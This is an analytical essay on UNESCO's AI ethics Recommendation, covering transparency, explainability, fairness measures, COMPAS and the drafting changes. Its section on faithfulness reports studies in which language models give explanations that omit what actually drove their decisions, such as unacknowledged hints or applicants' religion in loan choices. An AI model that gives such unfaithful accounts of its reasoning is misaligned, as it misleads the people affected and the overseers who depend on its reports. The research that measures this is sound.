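In paragraph 39, transparency means giving people appropriate information about an AI system to help them understand it and to foster trust. The information can cover each stage of the system's life and whether safety or fairness measures are in place. In paragraph 40, explainability means making the system's outcome intelligible, including how its parts contributed to it.

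A system can have either transparency or explainability without the other. A city could publish all the code and weights of a neural network that predicts burst water pipes, and residents would still not know why a crew had dug up their street. A bank could give a customer a clear and correct reason for refusing a credit card and reveal nothing else about its system. The Recommendation doesn't fully separate the two terms, though. It lists the factors behind a particular prediction under transparency, and paragraph 40 counts an outcome with serious effects as transparent only if a meaningful explanation comes with it.

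Paragraph 37 connects transparency and explanation to the right to a fair trial and an effective remedy, because people can't effectively challenge a decision whose basis they don't know. For example, a benefits office might stop a man's housing payments because its software has confused him with a namesake who moved abroad. If the letter tells him only that he is ineligible, he will probably send in his payslips, which won't help. If he learns that software matched him to a foreign address, he can settle the matter with a copy of his lease. A judge also needs to know what the decision was based on to rule on whether it was lawful.

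The states concluded from this that a lack of transparency "limits the areas in which these systems can be legally used". They also noted that liability rules need transparency to work, presumably because an injured person has to show what went wrong and who was responsible.

### One refused loan, explained three ways

Paragraph 38 doesn't specify what form the reasons should take. An organisation can give the rule itself, a feature attribution or a counterfactual. A small invented example shows how these differ.

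A credit union scores loan applicants on three inputs: monthly income in hundreds of pounds (I), years in the current job (Y) and payments missed in the last two years (M). It lends to anyone who scores at least 60.

score = 3I + 2Y − 10M

Ana earns £2,000 a month, has been in her job for four years and has missed two payments. Her score is 60 + 8 − 20 = 48, so the credit union refuses her.

The simplest explanation is the decision rule itself. The credit union gives Ana the formula, the threshold and the three inputs, so she can redo the sum and check whether the inputs are right. The explanation is complete because nothing else goes into the decision. This works only if the model is simple enough for a person to read.

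A feature attribution compares the applicant with a reference case and divides the difference in score among the inputs. If the average applicant earns £2,200, has six years in the job and has missed 0.5 payments, the average score is 66 + 12 − 5 = 73, and Ana is 25 points below it. Her missed payments are the main reason, accounting for 15 of those points (10 × 1.5), while income accounts for 6 (3 × 2) and time in the job for 4 (2 × 2).

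The result changes if the credit union compares her with successful applicants instead. Suppose they average £2,800 in income, seven years in the job and 0.4 missed payments, which gives them 94 points. Ana then falls 46 points short, with 24 due to income, 6 to time in the job and 16 to missed payments. Her low income becomes the main reason for the gap, though neither she nor the formula has changed. Both explanations are correct, but the credit union picks the reference group, and Ana would have no way of knowing that it had a choice.

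For more complicated models, lenders use methods such as SHAP and LIME. SHAP averages the effect of revealing each input over every possible order of revealing them, while LIME fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one case. According to *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), these after-the-fact methods have become close to a default in credit risk because lenders don't want to give up the accuracy of large collections of decision trees.

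A counterfactual is a change that would have led to a different decision. Ana needed 12 more points. Either an income of £2,400 or ten years in the job would have been enough. With one missed payment instead of two, she would have scored 58, which is still too low, and with none she would have scored 68. With one missed payment and five years in the job, she would have scored exactly 60. Which change is smallest depends on how one compares a pound of income with a year in the job. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) cites earlier arguments that counterfactuals are closer than attributions to how people reason and better suited to legal rights to an explanation.

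Lenders can also combine these methods with a language model that writes the letter. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) reproduces a refusal that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote for an applicant in a set of German loan records. The letter put the risk at 70%, against a limit of 25%, gave the length of the loan as the main factor and suggested asking for about 18 months instead. It matched the SHAP figures perfectly, but only a separate test with the changed application would show whether the lender's model would have approved an 18-month loan.

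### Can anyone explain a large neural network?

Under paragraph 40, AI actors "should commit to ensuring that the algorithms developed are explainable", and the paragraph's definition of explainability includes how each "algorithmic building block" works. The credit union's formula has three such blocks. A large language model has billions of weights, each performing an operation as simple as a multiplication, and explaining every one of them would still not explain the model's answer.

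Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) acknowledges that models learn their own strategies during training and that developers don't understand how models do most of what they do. The International AI Safety Report 2026, quoted by Computer Weekly, also warns that developers often find it hard to predict how such models will behave.

Researchers have traced a few small computations in AI models. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older and smaller model. To add 36 and 59, the model combined stored patterns, such as the result of adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, with some calculation. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding the digits and carrying the one.

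On a strict reading of paragraph 40, no large language model complies. The states left room for a milder reading, since outcomes only "should aim to be understandable", as appropriate to the context. The most sensible approach is to require more explanation when the stakes are higher. Decisions about loans and school places usually depend on a limited number of inputs, so an authority can accept some loss of accuracy and use a formula that people can read. A chatbot's recipe suggestion doesn't need a full explanation. Cases where officials use a language model to judge a file of letters and reports are harder, because the only reasons readily available may be the ones the model writes.

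### Do a model's stated reasons match what influenced it?

An explanation is *faithful* if it gives the factors that produced the output. For Barez and colleagues, this means that the answer depends on the stated steps and that no critical cause is missing. They also want the logic to be sound, though they accept that an explanation of bad reasoning can be faithful. They estimated that 21.7% of 1,000 recent papers on models that write out their reasoning relied on that text as a true account of the computation.

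Researchers usually test whether a model's explanation is faithful by asking a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the answer changes, the hint evidently made the difference, so a faithful explanation should mention it. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, which Barez and colleagues report, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

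Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended this test to 12 models with published weights, using 498 questions, six kinds of hint and 41,832 runs. Hints influenced the answer in 10,276 cases, and the rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. The models write working notes before their final answer, and a keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the notes but only about 28.6% of the answers. This matters for paragraph 38 because an organisation would normally send an applicant only the answer. Counting keywords is crude, and Young had previously found that three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 points apart, but classification alone is unlikely to explain a gap of almost 59 points.

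Exam questions with hints also differ from the decisions that paragraph 38 is about. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, came closer by testing seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. They produced two versions of each application that differed in one feature, such as the applicant's name or the formality of the writing, then checked whether the decision changed and whether the model's reasoning cited that feature. They counted a feature as an unstated influence if it shifted decisions by a statistically significant amount and the reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the decisions that changed.

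In a test with 2,500 artificial loan applications, one of these unstated influences was religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair with identical finances, the model treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable in one reply and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. The refusal would lead a person to try to pay off some debt, and give her no reason to suspect that a sentence about religion had mattered. Two of Google's Gemma models favoured formally written applications, by 3.3 and 4.4 points, without citing the tone.

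These effects are small, and the language model that altered the applications may sometimes have changed more than the intended feature. Arcuschin and colleagues discarded 42% of their candidate features after checking for this problem. Grok 4.1 Fast, from xAI, mentioned applicants' demographic features far more often than the other models did, sometimes only to dismiss them as irrelevant.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which tests whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict its answer in a similar case. They had 18 models answer questions from seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease and staff turnover, and explain their answers. Five other models then predicted each model's answer to a case that differed in one or two details, first without the explanation and then with it.

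The explanations helped for all 18 models, removing between 11% and 37% of the predictors' errors. An improvement from 80% to 84% accuracy, for example, would remove a fifth of the errors. A model's own explanation also helped more than one from a different model that had given the same answer, by between 1.7 and 4.3 points, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders can't infer.

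However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car run over four men and steering it into four women. It let the car continue, on the principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it steered into the men.

Explanations that help on average are useful to a regulator who examines thousands of decisions, but a person who has been refused once needs that one explanation to be right and can't tell whether it is misleading. All the models in these experiments are older than the best ones of late 2026, so the exact rates may have changed.

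Counterfactuals are easier to check, because a researcher can make the proposed change and run the model again. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) did this with seven models that predicted incomes, house prices and heart disease. When asked simply what would have changed a prediction, the models gave suggestions that nearly always worked but were mostly useless. For example, when asked what would push a house's price above $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 proposed the largest house in the data, with 10,000 square feet and five bedrooms, in 46% of cases. When asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually changed too little, and on the income data the share of suggestions that worked fell from 97% to 36%. The equivalent for Ana would be a letter telling her to earn £10,000 a month, or one falsely telling her that one fewer missed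 payment would have been enough.

Bigger models may do better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of suggestions that worked rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. However, the study tested ten models on only two fairly simple language tasks, and Mayne and Kearns's team saw no clear link between a model's general ability and its success. Kalyvas and colleagues also found that asking a model to identify its key reasons first made its suggestions more like human ones, but not more reliable.

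So an organisation that uses a language model to make decisions about people can't meet paragraph 38 just by forwarding the model's explanation of itself. It can change details in a person's application, run the model again and report which changes affected the result. It would have to repeat this several times, because the same model can give different outputs and explanations for the same input, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out. For credit decisions, *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) recommends using an auditable method to rank the reasons and a language model only to put them into words. Otherwise, a fluent letter can be more convincing than the true explanation, as *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* warns.

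### Privacy, security and trade secrets

Paragraph 38 allows for balancing transparency with "other principles such as privacy, safety and security". An explanation can reveal information about other people, for example if a lender in a small town justifies a refusal by describing a similar customer who defaulted. The easiest solution is to explain the decision using the applicant's own data. Sharing whole datasets is riskier, as the spread of the Enron emails showed.

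Security is a good reason for some secrecy about rules that people want to evade. If a bank publishes the exact amount above which it checks transfers, thieves will send slightly less. The bank can still tell a customer afterwards why it blocked a payment, and show the full rule to an auditor or a court.

Trade secrets are not among the examples in paragraph 38, and commercial confidentiality is not one of the ten principles, so the text gives little support to a company that relies on them to withhold information. In paragraph 51, the states also call for enforceable rules on access to information "of public interest held by private entities". Companies may still have protection under national law.

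Ana's case shows that their worry has some basis. If the credit union tells her that £2,400 a month, ten years in the job, or five years in the job with one missed payment would each have been just enough, it has given her three equations. If she also knows that the score is a weighted sum of the three inputs, she can solve them for the weights relative to the threshold, which amounts to the whole formula. A single letter about a large neural network would reveal almost nothing about its formula. The objection is therefore strongest for simple formulas, which are also the easiest for a competitor to devise without help.

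### "Appropriate to the context and impact"

According to paragraph 38, the level of transparency should always suit the system's context and impact, but the Recommendation doesn't specify who decides what is suitable. In paragraph 70, it lists four things for governments to consider: the field in which people use the system, its intended use, its audience and feasibility.

Feasibility is the most troublesome of these. If a company can't explain its model, a lenient regulator might decide that an explanation isn't feasible and excuse the company from giving one. Companies with the least explainable systems would then have the lightest duties. This is hard to reconcile with paragraph 37, under which a lack of transparency restricts where people can lawfully use a system. A government could respect both paragraphs by letting feasibility affect the kind of explanation it requires, and by keeping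 systems that allow no reliable explanation out of decisions about people's rights.

It is also unclear whether context can remove a duty altogether. The clause concerns the *level* of transparency, which suggests that context affects how much people learn and not whether they learn anything, and under the next sentence people should be "fully informed". But police who use AI to transcribe a suspect's phone calls can hardly tell the suspect while they are listening. They could rely on the balance with security during the investigation, though the text doesn't settle whether they have to tell the suspect afterwards. Under paragraph 64, states should develop international standards with measurable levels of transparency, which could make "appropriate" more precise, but the Recommendation sets no levels itself.

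## What does it ask for on fairness and non-discrimination?

Under the fairness principle (paragraphs 28 to 30), people in every country and social group should benefit from AI. Whoever builds or runs an AI system should also try to avoid discriminatory outcomes, and people who suffer from them should have an effective remedy. Other paragraphs add duties on stereotypes, training data, development teams and gender.

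The Recommendation does not define fairness. This is a serious gap because there are several reasonable ways to measure fairness. If what a tool predicts is more common in one group than in another, an imperfect tool can't do equally well for both groups on all of these measures.

### Access to AI, and the results it gives

A health ministry's app that tells people whether their symptoms are urgent could have problems with both access and bias. If it works only in the capital's language, farmers who speak another language can't use it. Translating it would fix that, but the app would still be biased if it missed more heart attacks in women than in men, and giving a biased app to more people would do more harm.

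Paragraphs 28 and 30 are mostly about access. States should work to reduce the gap between cities and the countryside, promote content in local languages and consider the needs of different age groups and of people with disabilities. The most technologically advanced countries have "a responsibility of solidarity" with the least advanced. The text doesn't name these countries or set an amount, so it would be hard to show that any of them had failed to meet this responsibility. Paragraph 30 also covers the quality of access, including connectivity, data and skills. Access is meant to be optional, since the preamble includes respect for some people's wish not to take part in every new technology.

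Under paragraph 29, AI actors should make "all reasonable efforts" to minimise discriminatory or biased outcomes. This is a duty to try, so an employer that tested its recruitment software carefully and still missed a bias could argue that it had complied. The sentence on remedies has no such condition, so a rejected applicant should have a remedy even if nobody was careless.

But she would first have to find out that she had a case. She sees one rejection letter, and only the employer can see that the software rejects women twice as often as men with the same experience. A right to complain won't help her much unless someone with access to all the results, such as an auditor or a regulator, compares them. Paragraph 43 of the Recommendation provides for audits but doesn't connect them to the remedy.

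### Stereotypes, development teams and gender

Under paragraph 66, states should require AI actors to disclose and combat stereotyping in their systems' data and outcomes, "whether by design or by negligence". This is one of the firmer duties, because the states agreed to require something of companies, not only encourage it. States should also ensure that training data do not foster inequality or prejudice. No developer of a large language model could meet that literally, since the training text includes old novels, newspapers and online arguments. Judging the model by what it produces would be more practical.

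Under paragraph 67, development teams and training data should reflect the diversity of the population. Diverse teams plausibly help, since a developer who uses a wheelchair is more likely to ask whether a self-driving car recognises wheelchairs. Paragraph 76 encourages standards for labelling datasets, including breaking data down by gender and other characteristics.

Gender is the only protected characteristic with its own policy area. Paragraphs 87 to 92 include some commitments that an outsider could check:

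- Public budgets should have dedicated funds for schemes that respond to gender differences (88).
- National digital policies should include a gender action plan (88).
- Ethical impact assessments should consider gender throughout (87).
- Public money for research and innovation should go to programmes and companies with clear gender representation (91).

Paragraph 90 deals most directly with biased results. It says states should keep gender stereotypes and discriminatory biases out of AI systems, and identify and correct any that get in. Paragraph 89 is far more ambitious, since it says AI should help eliminate gender gaps in areas such as pay, top management and unpaid care work. Employers would still have to close any pay gap that software reveals.

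### Which characteristics are protected?

Paragraphs 13, 19 and 28 contain the same list of protected grounds, the characteristics on which the law forbids or restricts unequal treatment. The list covers race, colour and descent; national, ethnic and social origin; gender, age and disability; language, religion and political opinion; the economic or social condition into which a person was born; and "any other grounds".

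The Recommendation's list of grounds doesn't include sexual orientation, gender identity, marital status or illness. The strongest argument for including them is that paragraph 28 refers to non-discrimination "of any kind in compliance with international law". The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which the preamble cites, ends its own list with "other status". In 2009 the UN committee that monitors the Covenant interpreted "other status" as covering sexual orientation, gender identity, marital status, health and place of residence. A government that disagrees can reply that the Recommendation doesn't mention these grounds and that applying it is voluntary.

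"Any other grounds" can't cover every characteristic, because any scoring system has to distinguish people by something. If it did, a bank that refused loans to people with large debts would be discriminating on the ground of debt. A sensible test is whether the characteristic resembles those on the list, because people can't easily change it, shouldn't have to, or have long been excluded because of it.

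AI systems can also disadvantage groups that legislators did not anticipate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* gives the example of a lender whose data happen to include several borrowers named Jamila who defaulted, so its model gives the next Jamila a lower score because of her name. If the name doesn't indicate her ethnicity, this is a mistake but hardly discrimination on a protected ground. The entry cites Creel and Hellman's argument that such arbitrariness becomes a moral problem when it shuts someone out everywhere, for example because all lenders use the same software.

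### Direct and indirect discrimination

A warehouse that deducts points from every applicant over 50 discriminates directly, because it treats people worse because of their age. Indirect discrimination happens when a neutral-looking rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage without adequate justification. If the warehouse prefers applicants who have never taken a break from work, it will reject more women, since women more often stop work to care for children. This is indirect discrimination unless the warehouse has a good enough reason for the rule. A fire service that tests whether applicants can carry a heavy hose also rejects more women than men, but it can justify the test because firefighters have to carry heavy hoses.

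The Recommendation does not use either term, but it clearly covers both kinds. Paragraph 29 is about "outcomes" and paragraph 66 includes negligence, so nobody has to prove that the warehouse meant to exclude women. But the fairness principle has no test of adequate justification, so a government would have to take one from its own equality law or from the general requirement of proportionality in paragraphs 11 and 26.

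### How bias gets into a system

Unrepresentative data are the best-known cause of bias. A tool learns most about the people who appear most often in its training data. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Buolamwini and Gebru showed in 2018 that the leading face-recognition tools worked worst for dark-skinned women, and traced this to training sets with too few women and too few darker-skinned people. The gap has since narrowed.

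Making the data match the population, as paragraph 67 suggests, does not always solve this. If one pedestrian in a thousand uses a wheelchair, a representative set of 10,000 pedestrians contains about ten wheelchair users, probably too few to learn from. The developer would have to include a larger share of them than the population has. Even equal numbers may not be enough. The encyclopedia describes a face-recognition tool trained on pictures of celebrities. Famous women wear more make-up than other women, so the tool learned to treat make-up as a sign of being female and did worse on ordinary women.

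Bias can also come from the labels, the answers from which a system learns. An employer looking for reliable workers may train software on managers' past ratings because reliability is hard to observe. If those managers called women unreliable for absences that they forgave in men, the software will reproduce their prejudice. Tools that predict crime have a similar problem because their developers train them on arrests, which depend partly on where the police patrol. Adding more ratings or arrests won't help, since they carry the same bias.

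Removing a protected characteristic from the data seldom prevents discrimination, because other information can act as a proxy, or stand-in, for it. In segregated American cities, for example, a postcode reveals a good deal about race, so a lender that uses postcodes but never records race may reject almost the same people as one that records it.

It is hard to define when something counts as a proxy for a protected characteristic such as race. One possible test is whether the two are strongly correlated. Another is whether the proxy predicts the outcome *only* because of its link to the protected characteristic, which would let a lender keep using postcodes because they also help predict income. On a third view, which Hellman defends, a postcode is a proxy for race because past housing discrimination explains the link between them. This view fits the Recommendation best, since paragraph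 29 asks AI actors to avoid "perpetuating" discriminatory outcomes as well as starting them. It is also the most demanding, because income reflects past discrimination too and no lender can ignore income.

Finally, a system's decisions can shape the data it learns from next. Suppose a tax office covers two districts with 1,000 restaurants each, and 10% of the owners in each hide income. It audits 80 randomly chosen restaurants in the north and 20 in the south, and finds about eight cheats in the north and two in the south. If its software learns from the number of cheats found, the north looks four times as dishonest and gets even more audits the next year. Dividing by the number of audits would correct this. A bank has a harder version of the problem, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

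Bias can arise even when nothing is wrong with the data or the model. The encyclopedia cites an advertisement for careers in science and engineering that was meant to reach men and women equally but reached more men. The researchers attributed this to other advertisers paying more to reach women.

### Equal accuracy, unequal errors

A developer can avoid all these sources of bias and still face a measurement problem. Suppose a tool checks two groups of 1,000 people to find those who have broken a rule. In group A, 400 people have broken it, and in group B, 200 have. The share of true cases in a group is its *base rate*, so the base rates are 40% and 20%.

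| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| True cases | 400 | 200 |
| People flagged | 400 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 240 | 120 |
| Share of true cases found | 60% | 60% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 60% | 60% |
| Innocent people | 600 | 800 |
| Innocent people flagged | 160 | 80 |
| False positive rate | 26.7% | 10% |

The tool finds the same share of offenders in each group, and its flags are equally reliable in each, so its maker could reasonably call it fair. But its *false positive rate*, the share of innocent people it flags, is 2.7 times as high for group A as for group B.

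The difference follows from arithmetic. Because 60% of flags are correct, there are two wrong flags for every three correct ones. Group A has more true cases, so it has more correct flags and therefore more wrong ones, and these fall on a smaller number of innocent people. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general formula, in which *p* is the base rate:

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (share of flags that are wrong / share that are correct) × share of true cases found

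The false positive rate is 0.4/0.6 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.6 = 0.267 for group A and 0.2/0.8 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.6 = 0.1 for group B. If the last two terms are the same for both groups and the base rates differ, the false positive rates must also differ, unless the tool makes no wrong flags or finds no true cases.

Any fix for this inequality creates another. The tool's owner could ignore a random five of every eight flags in group A, leaving 90 correct and 60 wrong flags and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups. But the tool would then find only 22.5% of the offenders in group A, against 60% in group B. Alternatively, a more accurate tool might find the same 240 offenders in group A with only 60 wrong flags. Then 80% of the flags in group A would be correct but only 60% in group B, so a flag would be stronger evidence of offending in group A than in group B.

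### The COMPAS dispute and the impossibility results

The best-known real case is COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were labelled high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were true. Chouldechova analysed 6,150 defendants from one Florida county, where 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white ones reoffended. Because these rates differed so much, a score that was equally reliable for both groups had to have different error rates for each.

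Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that estimate a probability. They set out three conditions. A score of 30% should mean a 30% chance of having the trait in each group (calibration). The average score should be the same in both groups among people who turn out to have the trait, and also among those who turn out not to. A tool can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal. They also showed that a tool can come close to meeting all three only if it is close to one of these cases. The proof applies however the score is produced, even if a judge estimates the risk by instinct.

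This conflict is much older than the COMPAS dispute. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) recounts how researchers studying school and employment tests found incompatible definitions of fairness in the 1960s and 1970s. The paper also proves that, however many fairness criteria a model satisfies, there is always another that it violates if the data of the two groups differ at all, even when the base rates are equal. The violated criterion may not matter to anyone, but the theorem does show that an organisation can't prove its system fair by completing a checklist.

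### Is the conflict as serious as it looks?

*What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* surveys how researchers respond to the impossibility results and finds that some relax the fairness measures while others rank them.

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, take the first approach. They argue that hardly anyone needs exact equality. When two groups' base rates are less than 20 percentage points apart, many possible tools can keep the gaps between the groups in the false positive rate, the share of true cases missed and the share of flags that are correct to five points or less. They then looked for suitable sets of people to flag in five real datasets. For employment in New York, where the base rates were 44% for women and 49% for men, they found one for every share of the population they tried to flag. For a Ukrainian school exam in German,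 where the base rates were 27% in the countryside and 9% in towns, they found none.

They searched using the true outcomes, so their results show that a fair selection exists, but not that a real tool could find it. Accuracy also matters a lot. In the example above, suppose the tool finds 60% of the cases in group A and 65% in group B, and that 65% of its flags are correct in group A and 60% in group B. Both differences are within five points and favour group A, yet the false positive rates are 21.5% and 10.8%. If 80% and 75% of the flags were correct, the rates would be 10% and 5.4%, which is within the tolerance. Improving a weak tool may therefore do more for fairness than adjusting its thresholds.

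The philosopher Brian Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that most of the measures aren't requirements of fairness. He imagines people who each receive a coin labeled with its chance of landing heads and are then assigned at random to one of two rooms. A program predicts heads whenever the labeled chance is above one half. Nobody could make a better prediction, and the program doesn't use the room assignments.

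Room A has 12 people whose coins have a 75% chance of landing heads and 8 whose coins have a 12.5% chance. Room B has 10 people with a 60% chance and 10 with a 40% chance. If the coins land as expected, ten people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. But the program wrongly predicts heads for 30% of the people who get tails in room A and 40% in room B. It wrongly predicts tails for 10% of the people who get heads in room A and 40% in room B. Hedden concludes that unequal error rates don't make a program unfair, and that of the eleven measures he considers, only calibration could be necessary for fairness.

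The argument works against anyone who thinks that unequal error rates are unfair in themselves. It is less convincing as a guide to real decisions, because race and sex are not randomly assigned, and both affect people's lives and therefore the data. Hedden acknowledges this, and accepts that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness. Critics, in a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, agree that the measures aren't necessary in every case, but think they might be in some of the most widely used systems. Calibration is also a weak guarantee. If both groups in each district repaid equally often, a bank could score all applicants by their district's average repayment rate and pass the test without looking at anyone's record.

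It is more practical to choose the measure according to what happens to the people flagged. If a flag leads to an investigation or a prison sentence, wrong flags do the harm, and the false positive rate matters most. If it leads to extra tutoring, a wrong flag does a pupil little harm, and the school should worry more about missing struggling pupils in one group more often than in another. This doesn't remove the conflict, but it gives a reason for accepting one inequality over another. The choice also need not be permanent. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) points out that the original proofs treat base rates as fixed, although people may change their behaviour in response to the system.

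### What the missing definition allows

Under paragraph 29, AI actors should "ensure fairness", and both Northpointe and its critics could have cited the paragraph in the COMPAS dispute. An organisation that must show its system is fair will naturally report the measure on which it does best. The innocent member of group A is the person most likely to object, but she may never learn that another measure exists. The measurable international standards that paragraph 64 calls for would not help her, because they cover only safety and transparency.

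There is a good argument for leaving a formula for fairness out of the text, because a measure that suits prison sentences would be wrong for tutoring, and 193 governments were unlikely to agree on one. But the governments could have asked every organisation to state which measure it uses and why, and to publish its results on the others. The ethical impact assessment in paragraphs 50 to 53 is an obvious place for this requirement, and a government can still add it to its own rules.

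### Bias in language models

Language models learn from text that people wrote, including its stereotypes. For International Women's Day in 2024, UNESCO and IRCAI, an AI research centre in Ljubljana, published *Challenging Systematic Prejudices* (van Niekerk et al., 2024), a study of OpenAI's GPT-2 and ChatGPT and Meta's Llama 2. It examined the words that the models associated with women and men, how positively they wrote about each, and how varied the texts were. According to Workplace Insight's *UNESCO study reveals evidence of regressive stereotypes in LLMs* (2024), one model placed women in domestic roles four times as often as men. Female names tended to appear with words like "home" and "children", and male names with "salary" and "career".

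These findings are now mainly of historical interest, since GPT-2 dates from 2019 and developers have long since replaced all three models. The study also measured the content of texts, which is the subject of paragraph 66, but a model that writes stories about housewives doesn't necessarily reject women who apply for loans.

The 2026 experiments by Arcuschin and colleagues are closer to paragraph 29 because they tested decisions, using pairs of applications that differed in one feature. Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured loan applicants from minority religions, the groups one would expect to suffer from bias. In 100,000 applications, that gap would change about 3,700 decisions. The two Gemma models favoured formal writing. Writing style is not a protected ground, but this preference could amount to indirect discrimination by language or ethnic origin, because people writing in a second language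 may find a formal style harder. A test that looked only for stereotypes about women would have missed both effects.

### Why checking for bias requires sensitive data

Calculating the false positive rates in the example requires knowing who belongs to group A. If the groups are ethnic or religious, paragraph 74 classes that information as sensitive, and many organisations avoid collecting it. COMPAS did not use race, and ProPublica could compare its errors only because it had each defendant's race from another source. An organisation that deletes such data can still discriminate through proxies, and it can no longer check whether it does.

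The Recommendation supports both privacy and the collection of data that can reveal discrimination. Under paragraph 73, states should provide safeguards for sensitive data, while under paragraph 76 they should encourage datasets broken down by gender "and other bases". Paragraph 11 might settle a conflict between privacy and open data, but it doesn't settle this one, because non-discrimination is a human right too. The conflict is sharpest in schools, where under paragraph 104 AI systems for learning shouldn't extract sensitive information from pupils. A school that follows this strictly may be unable to check whether its software marks down children from a minority.

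The problem is worse for small groups. Suppose a lender has records of 5,000 past applicants, of whom 100 belong to a minority and 80 of these would have repaid. If the true rate of wrongful refusal is 10%, the lender should expect to have wrongly refused eight of them, but chance could easily produce as few as three or as many as 13. A reliable comparison requires sensitive data on many more people. The numbers are smaller still for women within the minority. Bell and colleagues also show that dividing groups further can only maintain or increase the largest gap in base rates.

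Some ways of testing for discrimination need less personal data. Researchers can send a system invented applications that differ only in the applicant's name or religion, as Arcuschin and colleagues did, without collecting anything about real people. This is a good way to detect direct discrimination, but it can't show how often a system is wrong about real members of each group, because invented applicants never repay or default. For that, an organisation could ask a sample of people to state their ethnicity voluntarily and have an independent body hold the answers, so that the staff who make the decisions never see them. People who distrust the organisation are the most likely to refuse, and they may well be the people its system treats worst.

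## What did governments change between the drafts and the adopted text?

Between September 2020 and June 2021, governments made the Recommendation more detailed but described fewer things as rights. They gave people access to the reasons for decisions that affect them, asked for an "effective" remedy against bias, and added the sentence against social scoring and mass surveillance. They also removed people's right to know when an algorithm makes decisions about them, and removed sexual orientation and gender identity from the list of protected grounds.

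After a public consultation, the experts who wrote the drafts, not governments, made several of the changes between the first version and the adopted text, including a reversal on sharing code.

### From the first version to the vote

In March 2020 Azoulay appointed 24 independent experts from all of UNESCO's regions. They met online because of the pandemic, and in about six weeks they produced UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), dated 15 May.

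UNESCO consulted the public from June to August. More than 800 people and organisations responded online, and about 1,000 people took part in regional meetings and workshops. The consultation produced more than 50,000 comments, according to the cover page of the revised text of 7 September, UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Twenty-four experts could hardly have weighed that many in about a month, so the total is better evidence of public interest than of influence on the draft.

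Member states had until the end of the year to comment on the September draft. Only 48 of them, a quarter of the membership, did so, as did two observers. UNESCO's staff worked these comments into a new draft in early 2021, and government delegates negotiated it online from 26 to 30 April and from 21 to 25 June. UNESCO's rapporteur, Immolatrix Linda Geingos of Namibia, counted about 300 participants from 102 member states and 49 observers.

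The April session covered only a small part of the text, so delegates held extra consultations on 12 days over three weeks. They discussed more than 300 amendments to 108 paragraphs in a little over 40 hours, spending hours on some paragraphs. The chair, Adam Al Mulla of Kuwait, allowed only substantive amendments that mattered greatly to the country proposing them, and many delegates withdrew proposals that found no support. Delegates could not take decisions in the consultations, so the full meeting approved the paragraphs one by one in June.

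UNESCO's resulting *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) is dated 25 June. Its principles on privacy, transparency and non-discrimination differ from those adopted in November only in grammar and style.

Geingos recorded some of the disputes, but in most cases she did not specify whether a new phrase in the June text came from a government's written comment or from the negotiations.

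### The main changes side by side

The table compares the experts' two drafts, from May and September 2020, with the text UNESCO adopted. The numbers refer to the adopted text.

| Subject | May 2020 | September 2020 | November 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level at which privacy applies (32) | Not specified | "both at the personal and collective level" | Not specified |
| Knowing about algorithmic decisions (38) | Nothing | People "have the right to be aware" | People "should be fully informed" and can learn the reasons |
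| Code and datasets (39) | Transparency "does not usually include" sharing them | It "may also require" sharing them if serious harm to human rights is foreseeable | It "may also require" sharing them if there is a serious threat to human rights |
| Protected grounds (13, 19, 28) | Include sexual orientation | Include sexual orientation and gender identity; end in "other status" | Include neither; end in "any other grounds" |
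| Effort against bias (29) | "all efforts" | "all efforts" | "all reasonable efforts" |
| Remedy against bias (29) | Nothing in the fairness principle | "a possibility to have a remedy" | "Effective remedy should be available" |
| Social scoring and mass surveillance (26) | Nothing | Nothing | AI systems "should not be used" for them |
| How states apply the text (clause 2) | By "appropriate steps" | By "appropriate steps" | The same, but "on a voluntary basis" |

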